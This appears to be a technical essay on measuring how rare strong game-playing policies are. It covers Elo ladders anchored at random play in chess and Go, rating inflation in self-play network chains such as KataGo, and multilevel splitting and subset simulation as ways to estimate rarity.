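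Stockfish would hold the trophy 21.5 percent of the time and the random mover 0.000462 percent, a ratio of about 46,600 to 1. That ratio corresponds to a gap of 1867 rating points, 338 less than the gap between their ratings. If the ratings understated the gap, the trophy shares should have given a larger one, so this is evidence against the objection.

The disagreement of 338 points is a problem, because the two methods use results from the same tournament and would agree if rating gaps were additive. Most of it, 211 points, comes from the bottom of the ladder, where the ratings give a gap of 537 points between the half-random version of Stockfish and the random mover, and the trophy shares give 326. Between the full Stockfish and the half-random version, the ratings give 1668 points and the trophy shares give 1541. Murphy noticed an extreme case in a player that puts its pieces on squares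 of its own colour. It rated 8 points below the random mover, but its trophy share would put it about 300 points above.

One weakness of trophy shares is that a weak player's share depends heavily on rare upsets and draws against strong players, who nearly always hold the trophy. Some of those draws happened because Murphy reset the board before each of Stockfish's moves, so the program couldn't detect that it was repeating a position and sometimes drew games it was winning.

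The strongest objection comes from Murphy himself, who found during development that ratings often changed considerably when he added players, especially before there were any of middling strength. He suggested removing players at random and recalculating to see how much the ratings moved, but had no time to do this before the conference deadline. The figure of 1 or 2 percent therefore accounts for the order of the games but not the choice of players, which matters more.

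### Laskos and Muller on the Elo curve

All these ladders rely on the Elo formula, which describes an S-shaped curve called the logistic. Muller had objected that Laskos's first tests of the curve weakened engines only by limiting how many positions they searched. In nionita's thread, Laskos replied that he had since used versions of the engine Andscacs that play some or all of their moves at random. The logistic curve again fitted best, this time over a range of 3000 points. Laskos accepted that the curve would not fit engines that lose most of their games on time.

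Muller answered that all these engines were "practically identical" in a broader view. They search in the same way and judge positions by the same things, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. They go wrong when something important lies beyond the reach of their search, and how often this happens depends mainly on chess itself. Muller was therefore not surprised that they all followed one curve. He thought engines that lose because of a single gross blunder might follow a different one. He listed several kinds of engine that Laskos had not tested, including those that don't search and those that stop searching in the middle of an exchange.

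This describes the engines with limited searches better than the partly random Andscacs, which makes plenty of gross blunders. Laskos had therefore tested more than one source of error. But his partly random players all had the same good moves and the same kind of bad ones, and differed only in the proportion of each. Since rating gaps did not add up between players with different skills, such as the mater and the capturer, Muller seems right that success with one family of players is little evidence about a ladder that mixes several.

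According to nionita's thread, Laskos found that the random version of Andscacs played normal moves when he limited it to a one-ply search. With that limit, it won all 54 games against a copy that did move at random. Its developer, cdani, then released a corrected version. In *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, a 2017 TalkChess thread, Simon reported playing 100 games between the corrected version and Brutus RND. Each side won 6 and the other 88 were draws, so the two random movers, written by different programmers, were equally strong, as they should be.

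Simon also suspected that Laskos's partly random versions had played only each other, and Laskos agreed that they had. He expected different results against other programs. In the same thread, cdani ran a tournament in which the full Andscacs and five diluted versions played each other and seven ordinary engines. Each engine played about 600 games.

| Random moves in Andscacs | Rating | Share of points |
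|---|---|---|
| None | 1049 | 94% |
| 10% | −10 | 42% |
| 20% | −345 | 28% |
| 50% | −859 | 16% |
| 90% | −1400 | 6% |
| 100% | −1505 | 3% |

The shape is similar to that of Murphy's ladder. Playing one random move in ten lowered Andscacs's rating by 1059 points, and playing one in eight lowered Stockfish's by 954. With half their moves random, Andscacs was 646 points above random play and Stockfish was 537 above it.

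The total is much smaller than Laskos's, however. The full Andscacs was 2554 points above random play in this tournament. Laskos had put random play at −100 to −200 on the CCRL scale, where cdani listed Andscacs at 3169, a gap of about 3300 points. Some of the difference may come from the rating programs, since Laskos used Ordo and cdani used Bayeselo, which Laskos thought gave slightly lower ratings.

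Gaps in the range of opponents are another likely cause. Blass pointed out that all the ordinary engines were too strong to establish the ratings of versions with 20 percent or more random moves. Those ratings depend mostly on games between the diluted versions, with only about 50 games for each pair. The gap of 541 rating points between the half-random version and the one with 90 percent random moves means that the weaker version should score about 2 out of 50. A score of 3 would have implied a gap of about 480 rating points, and a score of 1 a gap of about 680.

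Laskos did not think a 200-point error in random play's rating mattered much. By adding up the results of matches between weakened engines, he estimated the distance from random play to a player that never loses from the starting position at about 4000 points, and he thought the best engines had already covered 3500 or 3600 of them. In 2012 he had suggested 30,000 points for nearly the same distance, based on an estimate of how often random play would find a safe move. He called his attempt to find an upper limit for engine ratings a "flimsy" kind of science, because a curve with a limit of 3800 and a curve with no limit fitted his data about equally well.

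## Go ratings and networks that start from random weights

Go has two advantages over chess for a rating scale that puts random play at zero. It can be played without draws, which in chess distorted the capturer's rating and supplied nearly all the points that random movers took from engines. Go also has long series of neural networks that start untrained and end far stronger than the best humans, with hundreds of versions in between to link the two ends of the scale.

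### Random play on a Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19 or, for short games, 9 by 9. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which comes off the board when the opponent occupies the last empty point next to it. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. White receives extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. A komi of 7.5 makes a tie impossible.

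A random mover therefore scores nothing against an opponent who is merely careless about finishing, because it has to end the game ahead. Without draws, the random mover's expected score against a deterministic opponent is exactly the share of deterministic policies that beat that opponent, with none of the uncertainty of up to one bit that draws cause. But measured gaps become infinite sooner, because there are no occasional draws like those that gave Laskos a figure for one-ply Andscacs.

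Random play in Go also needs a rule against players filling their own eyes. An eye is an empty point enclosed by stones of one colour. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent cannot occupy both at once, but its owner can ruin it by filling one of them. A player who chooses uniformly among all legal moves does this constantly. Its groups die, the captured area empties, the players fill it again, and the game hardly ever ends. Bernd Brügmann, who in 1993 wrote the first Go program based on random games, excluded moves that fill eyes from those games. *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, by Bouzy and Helmstetter, therefore calls them "almost random games".

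A reproducible definition of random play in Go takes much more detail than "choose a legal move at random", the short description that made random play attractive as a chess benchmark. Dailey posted one such definition to the computer-go mailing list as *java reference bot*, a specification for a standard Go program. In the program's simulated games, each move is a uniform choice among legal moves that do not fill a one-point eye. A player with no such move passes. The game stops after two passes in a row or after three moves for every point on the board, which is 243 moves on a 9-by-9 board.

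The eye rule also builds Go knowledge into the random player. Suppose that at 20 turns in a game, a third of the legal moves would fill an eye. A player choosing uniformly among all legal moves would avoid filling an eye on all 20 turns in only about one game in 3300, so the rule gives the random player nearly 12 bits of good play. Because the rule excludes policies that fill eyes from the base distribution, every competent policy becomes less rare.

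Small details of programming can change the distribution as well. One programmer who followed Dailey's specification picked a random empty point and, if a stone there would be illegal or fill an eye, took the next empty point in the list. A legal move that comes just after three forbidden ones is then four times as likely as it should be. The effect on strength seems to have been slight. In October 2008 this programmer's version had a rating of 1286 on the main server for Go programs, where two other implementations had 1290 and 1269. (These programs use random games to choose their moves, so they are much stronger than a random mover.)

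Another difficulty is deciding when a random player should stop. *Making my own simple bot*, a discussion on the Online Go Server's forum, describes a bot that plays until it has no legal moves left, unless its opponent passes. Another contributor's random mover leaves passing and resigning to GNU Go, a conventional program that predates neural networks in Go, so its rating would depend partly on GNU Go.

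Go also has few weak programs to test against. folkertvanheusden (2023), in *ratings list*, wanted his simple Go programs to play thousands of games against others of similar strength, which he estimated would take years on the server. He wrote his own tournament software and then looked for weak opponents, noting that chess programmers have the CCRL list for this.

### The Computer Go Server

The server is the Computer Go Server, or CGOS, where programs connect over the internet and play each other automatically. Dailey wrote the original version, and Hiroshi Yamashita now runs it. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best program of each year relative to GNU Go, which it rates at 1800. The server's scale does not start at random play. When CGOS reopened after a break of several years, it changed the komi on the 9-by-9 board from 7.5 to 7.0, so draws are now possible on that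 board.

If a random mover joined the server, GNU Go would beat it almost every time, so the random mover's rating would depend on which weak programs happened to be connected. The distance from GNU Go has been hard to measure even at the top of the scale, where there are plenty of programs.

CGOS calculates ratings in two ways. On the standings page, both players' ratings change after each game, while a separate list uses Bayeselo, which fits all the results together. One version of ELF OpenGo, a neural-network program from Facebook, was rated 3102 on the standings page and 3670 by Bayeselo. Yamashita told the mailing list that he had fixed the program's rating on the standings page at 3670 to remove the difference. By the Elo formula, a gap of 568 points between two players corresponds to odds of 26 to 1 in favor of the stronger one.

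Yamashita attributed part of the problem to the compression of ratings at the top. In his example, ELF is rated 3600 and is the only program at that level when a version of KataGo that should be rated 4000 joins the server. ELF drops to about 3550 and KataGo settles at 3950. The gap between them is still 400 points, but both end up 50 points closer to GNU Go. He thought this had happened repeatedly as stronger programs arrived.

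Such errors last because the server adjusts ratings slowly. Mark, a contributor to the mailing list, noted that the server's adjustments shrink over a program's first 200 to 300 games, until a single game can move its rating by at most 3 points. He found that early results largely determined the rating at that stage, and that the rating kept drifting for a long time afterwards. A program rated 568 points too low would need at least 190 wins to correct the error, even if every win earned the full 3 points.

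Bayeselo has no such lag, but its ratings drifted too. The evidence came from a discussion that began when Yamashita (2021) announced, in *CGOS source on github*, that he had published the server's code. Rémi Coulom had reconnected his program Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware as a version that had played on the server about three years earlier. He expected the two to be almost equally strong. The old version was rated 4065 and the new one 3618, a difference of 447 points.

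Coulom suspected that new networks could no longer reach such high ratings because the server had lost the programs that linked them to GNU Go. It had once had many programs that chose moves by simulating random games, without neural networks. They beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to the programs with networks. Without them, a new network's rating depended more directly on its results against GNU Go. The rating gap between GNU Go and the networks was larger when added up through the older programs than when measured directly, just as adding up the gaps from the random mover through the mater made the capturer look stronger than its own games did.

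Yamashita had seen something similar in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, the highest-rated woman in his calculation, scored 65 percent against other women professionals and 18 percent against men. Her rating was 1578 with all her games included and 1286 when he excluded her games against women. The two groups seldom played each other, so the rating gap between them depended on few games.

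Coulom asked whether treating both versions of Crazy Stone as a single player would fix the list. Yamashita tried it, and the combined player was rated 3778, but the ratings of other old programs hardly changed. Coulom decided this was not a good fix and that the Elo model was too wrong for the data.

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, gave examples of what the model leaves out. One is the ladder, a chase in which a group runs diagonally across the board while the attacker threatens to capture it at every step. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone in the far corner. Networks that learn without human help often misjudge this, and a program needs a lot of search to compensate. Coulom found that a version of Crazy Stone limited to 15 simulations per move had twice beaten a much stronger Leela Zero, both times because of very similar ladders. If three programs differ greatly in how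 well they read ladders, the gaps between them need not add up, however many games they play.

### An untrained network is not a random mover

Training a neural network is another way to get from random play to expert play. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. The network plays against itself, a training program uses the results to adjust the weights, and the improved network plays the next games. Each saved version can serve as a step on a rating scale, and several projects set the rating of the lowest one to zero.

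An untrained network is a particular player, though, while the random mover gives the average result of all policies. For each position the network assigns a probability to every move. With random weights these probabilities follow no useful pattern, but they are not equal, and the same weights give the same probabilities every time. A program that always plays the likeliest move thus turns an untrained network into one deterministic policy, and different starting weights would give a different policy that might be stronger or weaker. (Drawing many such networks is one way to estimate rarity by sampling.)

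How the program picks its moves also matters. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents games by QZero, a program that started from completely random moves. The games looked sensible when QZero always played its most likely move, but a game in which the same network drew moves according to their probabilities looked highly random.

Search makes the difference larger, because it lets even an untrained network use the rules to find some wins. Suppose the opponent has just passed. If the program passes too, the game ends and it can count the board, so a short search shows whether passing wins immediately. When it does, the searching program always passes, while a uniform random mover that treats passing as one of its 82 options on a nearly empty 9-by-9 board passes one time in 82. The searching program is the Go counterpart of the mater, the chess player that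 moves at random except to give checkmate.

This affects the most specific figure anyone has taken from such a curve. Shankar Sivarajan, who asked LessWrong for the rating of random chess play, looked at a plot of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains a chess network from random weights. He estimated by eye that the curve would meet the axis for zero training games at a rating between 150 and 300, with a lot of uncertainty, and wondered whether this was roughly the rating of a random mover.

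If the untrained network searched before moving, it would have found immediate checkmates. In chess that ability alone adds 181 points, so if the network is rated 150 to 300, the random mover would be rated between about −30 and 120. Longer forced mates and the rest of the Beal effect would lower the random mover's rating further. Blass put the whole effect at more than 1000 points. The intercept is therefore at best a rating for an untrained network on that project's own scale.

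After training, the same weights can have even more widely separated ratings with and without search. According to the QZero paper, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that mastered Go without human games, had a rating of 5185 with search and 3055 without it. That gap of 2130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. DeepMind tied this scale to earlier programs and human players, so its zero is not random play either. The untrained network started far below zero.

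### How a chain of networks gains points

The simplest way to rate hundreds of networks is to play each new one against the one before it and add up the rating gaps. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) reports that Leela Zero, a volunteer reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, used this method, and that people believe its ratings are inflated. The paper says gating makes the inflation worse. Under gating, a new network replaces the old one only if it wins a match between them by a large enough margin. AlphaGo Zero required 55 percent of the games, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

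Gating can make the rating curve rise faster than the networks improve. Suppose a new network is truly 20 points better than the old one, and the two play 400 games. Its expected score is 52.9 percent, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so it reaches the 55 percent needed for promotion about one time in five. When it does, its average score is about 56.4 percent, or 45 points, and the project adds those 45 points to the curve for a gain of 20. After a hundred such promotions, the curve has risen by nearly 4500 points, while the networks have improved by 2000.

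Even a network with no improvement has about a 2 percent chance of passing the test by luck, and if it passes, it adds at least 35 points to the rating. A project that keeps submitting candidates will eventually promote one of these. Counting only the candidates that pass therefore inflates the rating.

The chain can also gain points without luck. Suppose network B beats A in 60 percent of games, C beats B in 60 percent, and A beats C in 60 percent. A 60 percent win rate corresponds to about 70 points, so a run that goes from A to B to C and back to something like A adds 211 points, even though it ends with much the same network it started with. Such cycles can occur because each network trains on games by its recent relatives and may learn to exploit their particular mistakes. Morandin and colleagues saw these "rock-paper-scissors" trios often enough to doubt that a single number could describe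 their networks.

SAI, a Go program that also estimates the final score, played on the 9-by-9 board. It had no strict gating, so each newly trained network took over automatically after a fixed number of games. Morandin and colleagues did two training runs and linked about 1000 networks through some 13,000 pairings of at least 30 games each. Every network played the networks 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations before and after it in the same run. One in four also played a slowly changing panel of 16 networks, and one in three played the corresponding generation of the other run.

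The extra pairings provide several independent ways to estimate each rating gap, so one lucky match has less influence. They help less at the end of a run, because the newest network has no successors to play. Morandin and colleagues thought the last ratings of the second run looked inflated, possibly because those networks had mostly played weaker ones.

SAI's rating curve starts from zero at the untrained network, which, like all the others, searched 225 positions per move in the rating games. The curve rises very fast at first. When the team sorted the networks by rating into 20 equal groups, the one they picked from the fourth-lowest group was already stronger than a strong amateur. Four fifths of the networks were above that level, while a small number of early networks covered the range from random play to good amateur play, so the rating gaps between networks are largest near zero.

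### KataGo's thirteen thousand points

KataGo has the longest of these ladders. Its public run, in which volunteers supply the computing power, began in November 2020 and continues from the peak of its earlier private run. According to KataGo's website, the public run has produced more than 73 million training games and well over a million games played only for rating. The rating graph sets random play at zero. *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, which Wu posted on a Go forum under the name lightvector, lists the most reliably strong network of the time at 13,226.9, with a stated error of 12.4.

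Taken literally, a gap of 13,227 points means odds of 10^33 to 1 against the random player. At 120 points per bit, the rate for direct games against a deterministic opponent, it equals 110 bits. Wu warned against reading any rating this way. He explained that a gap of 1150 points means that the first player wins about three games out of four against players who win three out of four against others, and so on for six steps, not that anyone has seen one player beat another 750 times for each loss. On the same reading, 13,227 points represent 69 such steps.

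He called the choice of zero arbitrary. New rating games are played all the time, even between very old networks. If these games lower the estimate of how much the networks gained while KataGo was still at beginner level from 2050 points to 2000, every rating above that level drops by 50, even though nobody has learned anything new about the current networks. The stated error of 12.4 points therefore applies only to comparisons with networks within about 300 points, not to the distance from random play.

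Most of that distance lies low on the scale. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used four of KataGo's small early networks, rated between 10,144 and 10,684, as opponents. KataGo had therefore made more than three quarters of the climb to 13,227 before the project moved to larger networks. Wu's rule of thumb is that ratings grow with the logarithm of the amount of learning. If so, going from a thousand training games to a million adds as many points as going from a million to a billion.

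In the same forum thread, Bill Spight replied to Wu that players with a shared history often have similar strengths and weaknesses, so a player's rating depends partly on their opponents. KataGo's networks come from a single training run, so a small improvement in one aspect of play may decide many games between them but matter less against an unrelated opponent.

Ratings on a human scale are far lower. The website goratings.org, which Coulom founded, rates professional Go players. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates that one KataGo network would be rated 3951 there when it searches 64 positions per move, slightly above 3877, the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024. Zero on the goratings.org scale has no more meaning than zero on KataGo's. According to a contributor to the forum thread, when somebody complained that top Go players had lower ratings than top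 chess players, Coulom replied, apparently as a joke, that he had added 1000 points to everyone's rating.

KataGo's rating of 13,227 points, compared with the 3120 that separated Houdini from a random mover on Hair's chess list, doesn't necessarily mean that skill at Go is far rarer, because a longer contest can widen a rating gap without changing anybody's policy. A player who wins 60 percent of single games is 70 points ahead. If the two play best-of-nine matches instead and a rating program counts each match as one result, the better player wins 73 percent and is 176 points ahead. The same share of policies does at least as well against that opponent, so the skill is no rarer. A full-board game of Go is long and has many separate fights, so it may be more like a match than a chess game is.

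### Opponents from outside the family

Some recent projects avoid ratings based on their own earlier versions. QZero played on an online Go platform and settled at the rank of 5 dan, which the QZero paper equates to a rating of roughly 2000 to 2100 there. This rating compares QZero with the platform's other players but does not measure how much it improved from random play.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess network that was trained by self-play and then tested against fixed settings of Stockfish. Three versions from late in the run played 100 games each at two search levels. From the first version to the last, the rating rose 16 points at the lower level and fell 52 at the higher one, and chance could easily explain both changes. Over a further nine hours of training, measured 28 times, the rating rose 3 points. If each new version had instead been rated by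 matches against the previous one, and accepted only if it won, the ratings might well have shown steady progress over the same period.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixed one Go program's rating at 1000 and rated others relative to it. The ratings of unchanged programs still varied significantly when the set of players changed, and the paper warns that redundant or biased players can shift ratings even when the anchor stays fixed. Brian Lee gave a simple example on the computer-go mailing list five years earlier. If a rock-paper-scissors server has one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and two that always play scissors, rock gets the highest rating because it beats two opponents and each of the others beats only one.

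## Sampling random policies at the bottom and chaining above them

Ladders of engines or networks measure distances between players, but not how many policies play at or above a given level. A hybrid method would count those policies by sampling at the bottom of the scale, then use a rating ladder to extend the count to players too rare to find by sampling.

### The hybrid procedure

1. Choose a base distribution and a fixed field of opponents, and draw a large number of policies, say a million.
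2. Play each policy against the field and count how many reach each score. If 1000 of the million score at least 0.3, a policy at that level has a rarity of about 10 bits.
3. Have policies from several of these levels play the lowest players on the rating ladder, so that each level gets a rating as well as a rarity.
4. Fit a line through these points. Its slope is a number of bits per rating point.
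5. Extend the line up the ladder:

rarity of a strong player = rarity at the junction + slope × rating gap above the junction

The extension has to cover most of the scale, because sampling soon becomes impractical. Keeping the best of around 60,000 random samples gives 14.4 bits, and keeping the best of a million gives about 18, by the mathematics in an OpenAI post about optimizing imperfect measures.

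Every estimate above that level assumes that a rating point corresponds to the same number of bits throughout the scale. Nobody can check this in chess, but it is easy to check in a game small enough to solve exactly.

### A game of twenty answers

Suppose a policy is a list of 20 yes/no answers, each either right or wrong. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 policies, and the base distribution makes them all equally likely. Two policies play a match by comparing their lists, with some luck involved, and each extra right answer is worth 100 rating points. A policy with one more right answer than its opponent scores 0.64 on average, and one with four more is a 10-to-1 favourite. The game is defined so that rating gaps between policies add exactly.

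The table sets the rating of a policy with 10 right answers to zero.

| Right answers | Rating | Policies at least as good | Rarity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 616,666 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 500 | 21,700 | 5.59 |
| 16 | 600 | 6,196 | 7.40 |
| 17 | 700 | 1,351 | 9.60 |
| 18 | 800 | 211 | 12.28 |
| 19 | 900 | 21 | 15.61 |
| 20 | 1000 | 1 | 20 |

Suppose an experimenter who doesn't know these numbers draws 10,000 policies. About 207 of them will have at least 15 right answers, and about 13 will have at least 17. The chance that at least one is perfect is about 1 in 105. So the experimenter measures how rare it is to get at least 15 and at least 17 right, then extends the line through those two points to estimate how rare a perfect score is.

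Between 15 and 17 right answers, rarity rises by 4.01 bits over 200 points. At that rate, the next 300 points add 6.0 bits, which gives a perfect policy a rarity of 15.6 bits. The true figure is 20 bits, so this prediction overestimates how common perfect policies are by a factor of about 21. A line through 10 and 15 right answers predicts 10.4 bits, an overestimate by a factor of about 765.

The prediction of 15.6 bits misses by 4.4 mainly because rarity rises faster and faster as the number of right answers grows. Going from 10 right answers to 11 adds 0.5 bits, and going from 19 to 20 adds 4.4, yet both steps are worth 100 rating points. Chance explains less of the miss, since sampling only 13 policies at the upper level adds an error of about 1 bit to the prediction. Drawing more policies would measure the slope between 15 and 17 more precisely, but the prediction would still be 15.6.

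Fitting a curve helps somewhat. The parabola through the points for 10, 15 and 17 right answers predicts 17.8 bits, which puts the probability off by a factor of 4.5. But the sampled levels alone give an experimenter no reason to choose a parabola.

The random mover is an awkward place to start the ladder even in this game, because its rating gaps don't add. Gaps between fixed policies add perfectly here, but the random mover flips a coin for every answer in every match, which makes it a mixture of policies. By symmetry, it scores exactly half against a policy with 10 right answers, which implies a rating of zero and a gap of 1000 points to the perfect policy. Its score against the perfect policy is 0.0069, which corresponds to a gap of only 862 points, because in some matches it happens to get 13 or 14 answers right.

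### Changing the matches but not the policies

Each side adds a random amount, representing luck, to its number of right answers. If the organizers halve these random amounts, the better policy wins more often, and each right answer becomes worth 200 points instead of 100. Every rating doubles, so a perfect policy is now rated 2000 points above one with 10 right answers. The policies and their rarities in the table stay the same.

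An experimenter who repeats the whole procedure with the new matches finds half as many bits per point and again predicts 15.6 bits for a perfect policy. The error changes if the slope comes from one kind of match and the ratings from another. The noisier matches give 2.0 bits per 100 points. That rate adds 12.0 bits over the 600 points that now separate 17 right answers from 20, so the predicted rarity is 21.6 bits.

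Real ladders can easily mix conditions this way. Testers might use fast games for the weakest players, because they need millions of games there, and slow games for the strongest. If longer games reduce the role of luck, 100 points at the top represent a smaller difference between policies than 100 points at the bottom, and a slope measured at the bottom doesn't apply at the top.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

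There is a way to go far beyond ordinary sampling without using ratings at all. The perfect policy's rarity can be split into stages:

(21,700 / 1,048,576) × (1,351 / 21,700) × (1 / 1,351) = 1 / 1,048,576

The first factor is the chance that a random policy has at least 15 right answers. The second is the chance that a policy with at least 15 has at least 17, and the last is the chance that a policy with at least 17 is perfect. Expressed in bits, the three factors add up to 5.59 + 4.01 + 10.40 = 20.

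This method is called multilevel splitting. Engineers use a version called subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed to estimate how likely a building or bridge is to fail in an earthquake. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea back to the older splitting technique for rare events in processes that unfold step by step. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) introduces subset simulation with an example much like the 20 answers, the chance that a fair coin comes up heads on all m flips.

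Multiplying these chances requires no assumption about how players behave, unlike multiplying the odds of winning along a rating ladder. The perfect policies are a subset of those with at least 17 right answers, which are a subset of those with at least 15, so the sizes of the middle sets cancel in the product. There is no such cancellation in a chain of matches, because each result comes from separate games, so the total can be as badly wrong as it was with the mater and the capturer.

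The sets stay nested only if every stage ranks policies by the same score. On a rating ladder, the opponents change as the rating rises, and a policy that does well against strong players might fail against some weak ones. To apply splitting to chess, an experimenter would have to choose one group of opponents at the start, from very weak to very strong, and rank policies at every stage by their average score against the whole group. If the policies and opponents are deterministic, one game with each colour determines a policy's score against each opponent.

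The thresholds also need sensible spacing. A 1 in 1,351 chance is nearly as hard to measure as the rarities that made splitting necessary, and *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) warns that thresholds too far apart create a new rare-event problem. Adding thresholds at 18 and 19 right answers splits that step into three, with chances of about 1 in 6, 1 in 10 and 1 in 21. With 1000 independent policies at each of the five stages, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 0.45 bits. Ordinary sampling would need about 11 million policies, rather than 5000, to be as precise.

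Usually nobody knows good thresholds in advance, so the program sets them as it goes. It might keep the best tenth of the samples each time, a proportion Zuev calls nearly optimal. In one of Zuev's tests, the true probability was 10^(−10), or 33.2 bits. The program estimated 1.58 × 10^(−10) from 9,100 samples, an error of less than 0.7 bits. Ordinary sampling would need about 10^12 samples to get within 10 percent. Choosing thresholds from the samples makes the estimated probability slightly too high on average, according to *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023), but the bias shrinks as the number of samples per stage grows.

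### Refilling the sample above a threshold

If 1000 random policies include 21 with at least 15 right answers, the program has to turn these 21 survivors back into 1000 before it can measure the next stage. It copies them and then changes each copy many times by the following rule:

- Pick one of the 20 answers at random and reverse it.
- If the new policy still has at least 15 right answers, keep it.
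- Otherwise return to the old policy and count it again.

The survivors are a fair sample of the 21,700 qualifying policies, because every policy was equally likely to come up in the first draw. The changes keep the sample fair. If policies A and B both qualify and differ in one answer, A has a 1 in 20 chance of turning into B, and B has the same chance of turning into A. When all qualifying policies are equally common, as many copies change from A to B as from B to A, so the policies remain equally common.

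When some policies are likelier than others, as with networks whose weights are drawn from a bell curve, the program also needs to favour the likelier ones. In the version Zuev describes, it always accepts a change to a likelier weight, and accepts a change to a weight that is half as likely only half the time. Zuev proves that this rule, too, preserves the right distribution.

The program must count the old policy again after a failed change, or it will spend too much time on the better policies. A policy with exactly 15 right answers has only 5 changes that keep it at or above the threshold, while a policy with more has 20. If the program instead kept trying until a change succeeded, it would find in the long run that 13.4 percent of the qualifying policies have at least 17 right answers, when the true share is 6.2 percent. The error from that single stage would make the rarity estimate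 wrong by 1.1 bits.

The copies begin as duplicates of a few ancestors, so they need enough changes to differ from one another. Zuev recommends a change size at which 30 to 50 percent of changes succeed, because very small changes leave the copies too similar and very large ones nearly always fail. Reversing one answer succeeds 46 percent of the time at the 15-answer threshold but less than 10 percent of the time at 19. At 19, a policy with one wrong answer can change only by correcting it, which takes 20 attempts on average.

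### Copies that get stuck

The product of conditional probabilities is always valid, but the estimates in it can be very poor if the copies never reach some of the policies above a threshold. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe a system that can fail in two ways. Its probability of failure, estimated from 100 million ordinary samples, is 3.19 × 10^(−5). The less likely kind of failure seems closer at first because the measure of danger rises quickly in that direction. In a typical run, all the samples move that way from the second stage on and never reach the more likely kind.

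Kanjilal and Bect ran the standard method 10,000 times with 500 samples per stage. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10^(−5), almost exactly right, but a single run was typically off by a factor of about 80. Most estimates were far too low, and a few very high ones raised the average. Someone who did only one run would see no sign that anything was wrong. Using 4,000 samples per stage reduced the typical error to a factor of about 5.

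Their remedy is to divide the possibilities into regions and give each region its own thresholds, so that no region runs out of samples early. A good division with 500 samples per stage reduced the typical error to a factor of about 3, but a badly chosen one left it near 76, so the remedy works best if you already have some idea of where to look. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) also constructs cases in which moving step by step from common events to rare ones goes wrong.

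Chess could well contain traps of this kind. Policies that grab material might be the first to pass the early thresholds, and after a few stages every copy might descend from them. If strong play usually requires other habits, the program would count only the unusual material-grabbers that become strong, and would greatly underestimate how common strong policies are.

### Random networks in control tasks

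Existing studies of random policies mostly use ordinary sampling, on tasks that have a score but no opponent. Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 networks for each of three small designs (no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers) and ran each network 20 times on five control tasks. The table gives the best average score from any of the 30,000 networks on each task, and the score that the study counts as solving it.

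| Task | Solved at | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous (drive a weak car up a hill) | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar (the same with three fixed controls) | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −60 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance a rod) | −140 | −635.3 |

More than 3 percent of the networks without hidden layers solved CartPole, which puts the rarity of a solution at about 5 bits. No network solved any of the last three tasks. After 10,000 failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the rarity for a given design is above 11.7 bits, but we can't tell whether it is 12 bits or 100.

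In MountainCarContinuous, only the design with two hidden layers produced a solution, and fewer than 10 of its 10,000 networks scored above 90. When Oller and colleagues added bias terms, constants that shift each unit's input, the best score from that design fell to 74.2. Whether the sample contained a solution therefore depended on the base distribution, although changing the shape of the weight distribution made hardly any difference.

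Extending a line through the lower CartPole scores would make successful networks look rarer than they are, the opposite of the error in the 20-answer game. The number of networks falls steadily as the score rises from 10 to 190, then jumps in the top group, from 195 to 200. A network that balances the pole well keeps it up until time runs out, so networks of very different quality get the maximum score. In MountainCar, most networks get the lowest possible score, which leaves few other scores to fit a line to.

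*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested whether statistics from random networks can at least rank tasks by difficulty, using simulated robot arms that reach for a target. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and a standard learning program took longer to master it. The researchers then drew 10,000 random networks per task and calculated how much a network's weights reveal about the reward it will get, a measure from *Policy Information Capacity* (2021). A higher value is supposed to mean an easier task.

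When the arm earned more reward the closer it got to the target, the measure was 4.005 for a short arm with one joint, 4.153 for a longer one and 4.200 for the arm with two joints, so it ranked the three tasks in exactly the wrong order. A related measure, which concerns only the best behaviour, made the two-joint task look easier when the arm was rewarded only for reaching the target, though learning was much harder with that reward. In the one-joint tasks with gradual rewards, no random network had an average reward near the maximum. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the samples came mostly from regions of poor performance and so held little information about good policies. The hybrid procedure also has to infer what happens near the top from policies far below it.

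*Bad-Policy Density* (2021) proposes a measure much closer to rarity, the share of deterministic policies that fall below a chosen level. If that share is b, the rarity of reaching the level is −log2(1 − b) bits. The share is hard to read for strong play. In the 20-answer game, it is 0.9987 for a level of 17 right answers and 0.999999 for a perfect score. These shares are nearly equal, but the corresponding rarities differ by more than 10 bits.

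### Counting weight settings

*Density of states in neural networks* (2024), by Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, uses a counting method from physics to reach networks that ordinary sampling would never find. It counts how many settings of a small network's weights produce each number of errors. Each weight is either +1 or −1, so even 100 weights have about 10^30 settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

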